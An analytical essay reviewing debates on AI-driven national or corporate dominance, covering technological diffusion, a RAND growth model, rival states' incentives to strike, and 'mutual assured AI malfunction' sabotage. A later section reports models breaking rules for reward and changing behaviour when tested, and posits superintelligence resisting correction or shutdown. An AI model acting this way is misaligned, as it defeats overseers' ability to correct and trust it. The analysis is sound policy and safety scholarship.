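Davidson considers technological diffusion, the spread of technology to others through trade, copying, publication or theft, the most serious objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies. Diffusion in AI has been fast too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing how performance rose as the model did more computation before answering.

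Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who has studied diffusion in earlier industrial revolutions, argues that a country rises when it spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. He rejects the common assumption that countries rise by dominating the newest industries. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, recalls that in the 1980s American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the American economy the world's largest, according to a *New Yorker* passage that Princeton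 University Press quotes on its page for the book.

If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best models may not gain the most from them. China could gain more from slightly worse models if its factories adopted them sooner. But Ding's history doesn't imply that leads always shrink. The United States did become the largest economy, and a country that had the best models and also adopted them fastest could still extend its lead. Also, none of his cases involved a technology that could do research.

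Copying between countries has often depended on people who carried knowledge with them. Samuel Slater learned cotton spinning in England, moved to the United States, and within a year developed the country's first viable cotton-spinning mill. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits this with starting the rapid growth of Rhode Island and New England. In its model, the more capabilities an industry requires, the more a country's chance of catching up depends on the capabilities it already has. By that logic, China and Germany could copy an advanced robot much more easily than a country with little industry could.

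Davidson expects a lot of diffusion after AGI unless a government works hard to prevent it. AI would give the United States abundant intellectual labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are elsewhere. American companies could earn a great deal by combining the two. In his example, workers in a German factory follow instructions from an American AI system to build better robots. Competition among American AI companies might let the German firm keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, and they might build the next generation there.

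To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its companies and citizens richer. It would also have to keep out spies and hackers, and stop foreigners from buying a chip or a robot and taking it apart. Blocking sales would lower American output while raising the American share of future world output, and few voters are likely to want that trade-off. Davidson thinks a government might make the effort if a small group had seized power and wanted dominance for its own sake. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. President Trump, however, loosened those controls by approving H200 sales to China.

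Technology has also kept spreading despite the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that developers and scientists in both countries widely use Chinese models with published weights. Scientists at American and Chinese institutions use them at broadly similar rates, which suggests that they choose models for their usefulness, not their nationality. Patents, however, tend not to mention Chinese models, so national origin may matter more once a company tries to sell an invention.

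Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in a 2019 essay for AI Impacts that gradual progress could still produce a decisive lead, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. In an online exchange about Davidson's post, he pointed out that leaks and copying happen at human speed. If the leader's economy were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers might still need months to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks should also fall sharply once AI replaces human researchers. No employee would know the important secrets, a foreign spy could not join a research team made up of AI systems, and the leader could prevent leaks from its AI systems more easily than from a whole industry of people.

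Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he doubted that spies account for most diffusion, because companies also reveal a lot by publishing and selling. He added that followers would have their own AI, and he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with extra clues. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining followers whose AI was much worse. Davidson then estimated that, in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He conceded that a German company relying on Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up.

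They still disagreed about whether followers could then catch up. Davidson thinks software progress must eventually slow down, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed many years to build factories and robots, followers could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo expects the leader to build them while its software is still improving, so that it would own more than half of the world's useful machinery before its rivals had comparable AI. The argument about diffusion therefore depends mostly on how quickly a lead in software becomes a lead in factories. Nobody has evidence on that yet, because no AI system has run factories on the scale of a whole economy.

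A rival can prevent economic dominance by staying close to the leader, even if it never overtakes it. In the leader-and-follower model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), knowledge spreads quickly while the gap is wide and slowly once it is narrow. If real diffusion works like this, followers will usually trail the leader, but seldom by a very wide margin.

A critic of Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that companies sell their technology because the revenue pays for more research, so a project that keeps everything to itself should fall behind competitors that sell. Others in the same discussion suggested that a company can sell a service while hiding how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and that a government can tax a fast-growing economy to pay for a secret project. States can also prepare to copy a rival's technology. CNAS (2026), the think tank where Paul Scharre works,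 has advised the United States to get ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

### Breakaway groups and resources in space

If a bloc outgrows everyone else, some of its members could then outgrow the rest of the bloc in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc, since they could be the next to fall behind.

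Davidson thinks a bloc could hold together if its members shared an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no subgroup would later use to exclude the rest. Members might also use AI to make binding promises, or accept the risk of being excluded, as people who stage coups accept the risks they face. A single country has an easier solution, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. This answer is convincing for a country but less so for the alliance of democracies that Davidson thinks most likely to try, since no government has authority over all its members and together they produce barely half of world output.

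Diffusion could also undo a country's dominance later. Once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth will slow and others can catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by seizing resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output and claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy would keep a permanent lead in resources even after others matched its technology.

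But it is unclear whether the race into space would increase a country's share. A country with 60 percent of world output might get 60 percent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. It would gain more only if the first to arrive could claim nearly everything. Davidson does not settle this, and he explains more clearly how a country could keep its dominance than how it could first achieve it.

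It is also doubtful that output on this scale amounts to domination. Sam Winter-Levy told Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that his post should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead in wealth would also be far ahead in technology, and would probably find a way to neutralise those weapons eventually. If so, growth alone isn't enough, because the country would still have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

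### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

In Davidson's equation, growth depends only on size. The equation leaves out diffusion, which he considers the main obstacle. Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), includes both size and diffusion in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening the leader's economic lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The leader need not want to dominate anyone, and Sytsma does not claim that it could force others to obey.

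The model has two economies and four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how productive their AI and other methods are. The deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use AI. The other two are gaps in hardware, such as chips and data centres, and in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. After that, feedback among the gaps determines how they change.

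When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on two loops. Copying and saturated markets tend to close the gaps. But wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. If copying closes the technology gap when nothing else is happening, the lead still grows whenever

βρ > λₓλ_z

- β (beta) is how strongly a lead in deployment improves the leader's technology.
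- ρ (rho) is how strongly a lead in technology increases the leader's deployment.
- λₓ (lambda-x) is the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative when copying closes the gap.
- λ_z (lambda-z) is the same rate for the deployment gap.

In Sytsma's simulations, the gaps close fastest when λₓ = −0.3 and λ_z = −0.36, which have a product of 0.108. If β is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, their product is 0.30, which is larger than 0.108, so the lead grows. If β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.3, their product is only 0.06, so the lead shrinks.

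The model measures the gap between two economies as the logarithm of their ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. In the growing case, the gap eventually doubles about every three years, and a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. In the shrinking case, the gap eventually halves about every eight years.

Fast-growing use of AI is likely to run short of chips and electricity. After that, the lead depends on how much income the leader puts into new hardware. Suppose β and λₓ stay at 0.6 and −0.3, and a lead in hardware fades at 20 percent a year. If extra income flows into hardware at a rate of 0.05, which Sytsma equates with spending about 5 percent of national output on AI infrastructure, the lead shrinks. At a rate of 0.1, which he compares to wartime mobilisation, the lead grows. Scarce hardware can therefore protect a leader that is rich enough to keep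 buying it. Slow investment in ordinary capital mostly delays the outcome.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The lead shrank in about 21 percent of them. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining 28 percent, the lead was still growing after 20 years, but the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached it rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after two years.

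These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are a poor guide to the future. He let λₓ vary from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value means that a lead in technology helps the leader extend it, which is how he represents an intelligence explosion. The lead then grows whatever the other values are. Five eighths of the range is positive, so his choice of range guaranteed divergence in about 62 percent of the runs. The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesses, including that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra software progress for itself after others had copied what they could.

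Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the loop between deployment and technology drove two. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs had no intelligence explosion, and roughly one in 18 of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with nearly four in five of the rest. As Sytsma emphasises, dominance in his model does not require an intelligence explosion, but it was rare without one, and slower. His shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without.

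He also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows both its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

| Driver of the lead | Follower's policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
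|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Acting sooner helps, and strong denial works against an intelligence explosion about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early enough. These success rates are low partly because the modelled policies are small. Even strong denial lowers λₓ by only 0.06, enough to turn it negative in 12 percent of the draws with an intelligence explosion. A follower that could disrupt the leader's research more severely would do better. The policy also assumes that the follower controls something the leader needs, and a country far behind in AI might not. The high success rates without an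 intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs.

Some of the model's other assumptions favour the leader. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, which removes a bottleneck that might slow the leader, although Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption would not rule out dominance. The feedback also never weakens as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if large gaps made copying easier, a lead that grows without limit in the model would level off, though possibly at a very high ratio. The model has only two economies, so third countries cannot form alliances or sell to both sides. It also leaves out trade in goods, gives each economy a single good and a fixed savings rate, and assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts.

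The model is more useful for showing what to watch. Even if Chinese AI models nearly match American ones, the economic gap may not close, because the two countries could still diverge in deployment and data centres. Sytsma points out that China might also gain the advantage in these areas, since it has shown that it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a huge scale. This agrees with Ding's emphasis on adoption, although the simulations suggest that without an intelligence explosion, a country would need very heavy investment to turn faster adoption into anything like dominance.

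### A single company

Davidson ends by asking whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors catch up, while a government has to restrain many firms that all want to sell.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, then use its better models to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, since AI would do far more of it than people.

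But thinking alone does not produce goods. The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its factories, machines, buildings and equipment. Davidson values the existing stock at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. He supposes, generously, that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival develops comparable AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have

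$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. Even the first trillion would be hard to acquire, since it exceeds what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. With a doubling time of two months, it would reach about $23 trillion, still far too little. He therefore judged that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not. The company would need a strong monopoly, machines that copied themselves extremely quickly, and a government that let it happen.

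He later decided that the nine months should start once the company's AI has been through an intelligence explosion in software, not when it first reaches AGI. Much smarter AI might learn more from each robot it built, and the company would have had longer to experiment with robots. This makes a one-month doubling time more believable, and he now thinks a company is more likely to succeed than he did at first.

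He still bet against it in the discussion that followed. The most plausible version he could describe had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time of about one month and falling. Six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion in six months, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

Existing firms could also hold out for a large share of the profits. ASML, for instance, could turn down a company with superintelligence and work with its rival six months later. Kokotajlo thought the company could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it, or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because firms like ASML keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. He also thought that going to ASML's suppliers would take many months,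 and by his own estimate the company would have only about six.

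## How rival states would respond to a bid for dominance

A state that tried to dominate the world with AI could cause a disaster without getting near its goal, because other governments would react. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in an American race to superintelligence. The United States could lose the race. It could provoke a war, perhaps a nuclear one. Or people could lose control of the AI, and no country would win.

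Racing for superintelligence can make a state more likely to lose the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet trying to get there first, but an American crash programme might persuade it to start. Such a programme would also create secrets worth stealing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

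### The security dilemma

A country that feels unsafe may buy weapons only to defend itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are defensive, so it buys weapons too, and both end up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It is easier to manage when each side can count the other's weapons, as the superpowers could with planes and missiles.

AI strength is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and frequently wrong, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or design weapons. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. As a result, both sides could expect to win a war.

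Mistaken fears can be dangerous too. If a government wrongly expects AI to become able to destroy its nuclear arsenal in a single strike, it may prepare to launch its missiles sooner in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that automated launch systems might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

A government may also mistake a company's progress for a state project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. The Chinese government might therefore see a bid for dominance in the work of companies that the US government barely directs.

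### When a rival would strike

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when fear might lead to an attack. A government rates its loss from permanent subjection to a rival at 100, and its loss from attacking the rival's AI programme, including any retaliation, at 20. If it sees a 30 percent chance that the programme will end in its subjection, its expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 100 = 30. That is more than 20, so it attacks. It would wait if the chance were below 20 percent.

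Patell and Guest identify three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival puts the probabilities of these claims at 75, 80 and 50 percent, each given the ones before, their product is the 30 percent in the toy case.

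| Toy case | Expected loss that a strike would prevent | Cost of the strike | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 | 20 | Strike |
| Reassurance: the rival now sees a 30% chance that the leader would use its advantage this way | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 | 20 | Wait |
| Doubt: the rival now sees a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 16 | 20 | Wait |
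| The strike has only a 50% chance of working | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 20 | Wait |
| A cheap cyberattack has a 50% chance of working | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 5 | Strike |

Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent a war, though a government that would never fire missiles at a data centre might still try to hack it. A rival that is only just reassured enough not to attack could also change its mind after one alarming intelligence report.

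Patell and Guest discuss two reasons why reassuring a rival is difficult. First, promises have to hold through a huge shift in power. A state normally keeps its word partly because other countries can punish it later, but they could do little to a state that dominated them. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint and break its promise once it had the advantage. Second, intentions change. The leaders who made the promise might lose office, or might want more once they could have it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, conclude that no state could trust a rival with superintelligence, and that American assurances would not comfort Russia. They may be right about a rival that is certain of American dominance, but a rival with ordinary doubts about it would need much less convincing.

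Governments have considered attacks of this kind before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both countries developed nuclear weapons.

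Experts disagree widely about how likely states would be to attack a rival to stop it from developing advanced AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that would raise or lower the risk. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of estimates and that of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that an attack would happen: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computer research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger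 because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports that in the war game *Intelligence Rising*, states that fell behind frequently started a conflict to stop an adversary from locking in its dominance. These conflicts sometimes led to bad outcomes even when work on AI safety had gone very well. The games are weak evidence about real governments, since players face no real consequences for starting a war and already know that the game is about transformative AI.

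### Why the case for racing also predicts intervention

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and informed enough to know this. But then China would know it too, would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and would have to act before the project succeeded. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might look less risky than waiting.

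China might steal the technology instead. This leaves the United States with a dilemma: if spies can get in, China can keep up, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
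- It might hide the project. It would have to conceal the construction, electricity use, supply chains and movements of researchers, which they think is unlikely to work.
- Its rivals might believe they could still win. That requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so China has good reason to think it can keep up. This should make an attack less likely for now. That protection would disappear if the American lead suddenly widened, as advocates of racing hope it will.

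Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead regard it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is more than one in nine, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

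The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think even the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who thinks the United States could avoid all three would choose a much higher payoff.

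They also explain why a government might race even if it saw the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence if they race, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, racing looks safer. But this example leaves out war. If racing also raised the risk of an equally bad war by more than 10 percentage points, holding back would be better. Holding back would also be better if an agreement cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 percent.

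The argument applies only to people who want a decisive advantage. A government that wants better chips, a stronger economy and a modest lead in AI gives its rivals much less reason to attack, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to those aims.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect rivals to intervene, but they want to build a system of deterrence on it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to disable its project first. They think this already describes the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. They set out a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

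1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly corrupting a model or its training data, or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Bombing those data centres or power plants.
5. Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI, which could lead to a wider war.

They compare the second step to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered. A state could try to protect its chips by burying them, but an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

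To keep this system stable, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, recommends that states make clear what would provoke them, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals check that a site is not training a dangerous new model. It also recommends that states not fortify their AI projects. It even advises American companies to aim for security that would stop terrorists but not a superpower's spies, because stronger security would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers who work for them. Aschenbrenner, who feared theft, wanted security strong enough to stop those spies.

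Critics doubt that a state could see enough of a rival's work to know when to attack. According to the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, intelligence about AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would improve visibility. This is a fair defence of inspections, but states would be relying on spies until they agreed to allow inspections.

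The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose fully autonomous AI research as the trigger for sabotage. But companies are handing over research to AI gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already have begun. In a later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney warns that a leader could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without taking any single step big enough to provoke an attack.

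Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. A vague line works well against actions that everyone recognises as hostile, but less well when the leader thinks it is doing ordinary business, as an AI company training its next model probably would.

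Rapid AI progress makes both problems worse. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, argues that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give rivals months or years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the plan must assume that AI development passes through a stage at which outsiders can detect and stop it, and that stopping it then prevents smarter-than-human AI.

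A state might also hide its computing power or spread it out. Delaney considers underground data centres and training runs divided among many sites, but argues that AI chips are now highly concentrated and that moving them would be slow and expensive, and rivals might catch up in the meantime. His argument is convincing for the next few years. In the long run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, and sabotage would then have no obvious target.

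Even today there may be too many targets. According to the RAND essay, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued that sabotage may not deter a determined rival, because abandoning its project would be about as bad for it as losing the project in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage and the effort of guarding against it would still slow the project down. They also think that few states would carry on regardless of the consequences, and that any state that did would give others clear evidence of its intentions.

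Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that a reviewer can take the idea seriously and still be far from treating sabotage as the default. Cyberattacks are by far the most believable part of the plan, because states already carry them out against each other and they don't require bombing a nuclear power.

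### When a rival can see that it is losing

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect openness to keep the peace, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) suggests that it could lead to conflict. The paper assumes that states have not agreed to prevent dangerous AI, and concentrates on scenarios in which AI takes over most AI research. It predicts that the leader's advantage in both AI and weapons would keep growing from then on.

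One analysis describes three possible outcomes if such systems prove feasible: one superpower dominates the world permanently, a superpower that is falling behind starts a war, or people lose control of the AI. War becomes likely if progress is predictable or if rivals can see into the leader's programme, because at some point they realise that they are going to lose and have one last chance to prevent it.

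The two accounts are compatible. Openness reassures rivals when the leader has stopped short of a dangerous level, but alarms them when the leader is pulling away. Inspections therefore need to come with agreed limits on what each side may build.

Middle powers would have few good options. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the study predicts that superpowers will develop their own supply chains within a few years. A smaller nuclear power could threaten to use its weapons, but it would struggle to specify what would trigger their use, and it could not carry out the threat gradually. Many countries might simply ally themselves with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the study calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to develop superintelligence first,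 avoid a major war and keep control of its AI. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the superpower ignored its sovereignty.

The study works out the consequences of a set of assumptions, so it is not independent evidence for them. According to the study, the future becomes much harder to predict if AI progress levels off before AI can automate research.

### Losing control of the AI

Superintelligence might pursue goals that nobody intended, although both sides in the debate about state and private power usually assume that someone will control the most capable AI. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, but different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. Rendall and colleagues add that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so such a system might resist people who tried to correct it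 or turn it off. It could do so without being conscious or hating anyone.

There is some evidence of these problems in existing models. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems have knowingly broken rules to get a reward, and that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. None of this proves that superintelligence would try to take over. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI systems pose a large threat to human survival, or that they pose none.

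A race makes the danger worse, since a rival might get ahead while a state spends time on safety. Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers in different countries to share what they learn. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved too fast for any rival to keep up, but that this pace would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. They add that AI capable of defeating every army would be an immense threat to its own makers if it escaped their control.

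Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that governments in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than lose to a rival. They compare this thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

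This danger also gives rivals a reason to cooperate, because no country benefits when another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states could share ways of controlling AI for the same reason, even if they agreed on nothing else.

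### The case for racing

Advocates of racing worry that if American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, an authoritarian government would gain superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner fears could make a dictatorship permanent. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who oppose a race for dominance, agree that a voluntary pause would probably fail. Armed forces want many of the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

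Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead would make AI safer. A country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead for safety work during an intelligence explosion, which a country in a close race could not do. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a deal. As Amadori and colleagues recount, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei has similarly hoped that a coalition of democracies could turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage.

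Rapid progress toward AGI might reduce the risk of war. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might help states monitor arms agreements and avoid misjudging one another, but these benefits might arrive only after the most dangerous period.

The main weakness of Aschenbrenner's plan is its timing. He would offer the deal when China knew it was going to lose, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack. He recognises this risk and hopes the offer would prevent last-ditch sabotage. But China would have to trust the promise of a country that might soon be able to break it without consequences. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern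 for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

People also disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues work in Britain and the United States and are strongly committed to Western values, but they say they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory after years of running their games, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They consider that far better than a global catastrophe. Others would accept a considerable risk of war to prevent a Chinese victory. Fear of handing China the lead is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a mutual halt that each side could verify.

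### Whether the United States and China are racing

American politicians often talk as if an AI race were under way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors objected that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would not simply wait for it to succeed. In 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. That September he played down calls for a slowdown.

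American policy is less consistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which it would have little reason to do if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world. Rendall and colleagues also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. American behaviour looks more like support for a profitable industry than a state programme to dominate the world, though a worried rival might not see the difference.

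The evidence on China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the claims that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from looser rules and more public money. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But some Chinese companies do have that goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Public statements also would not reveal a secret government programme.

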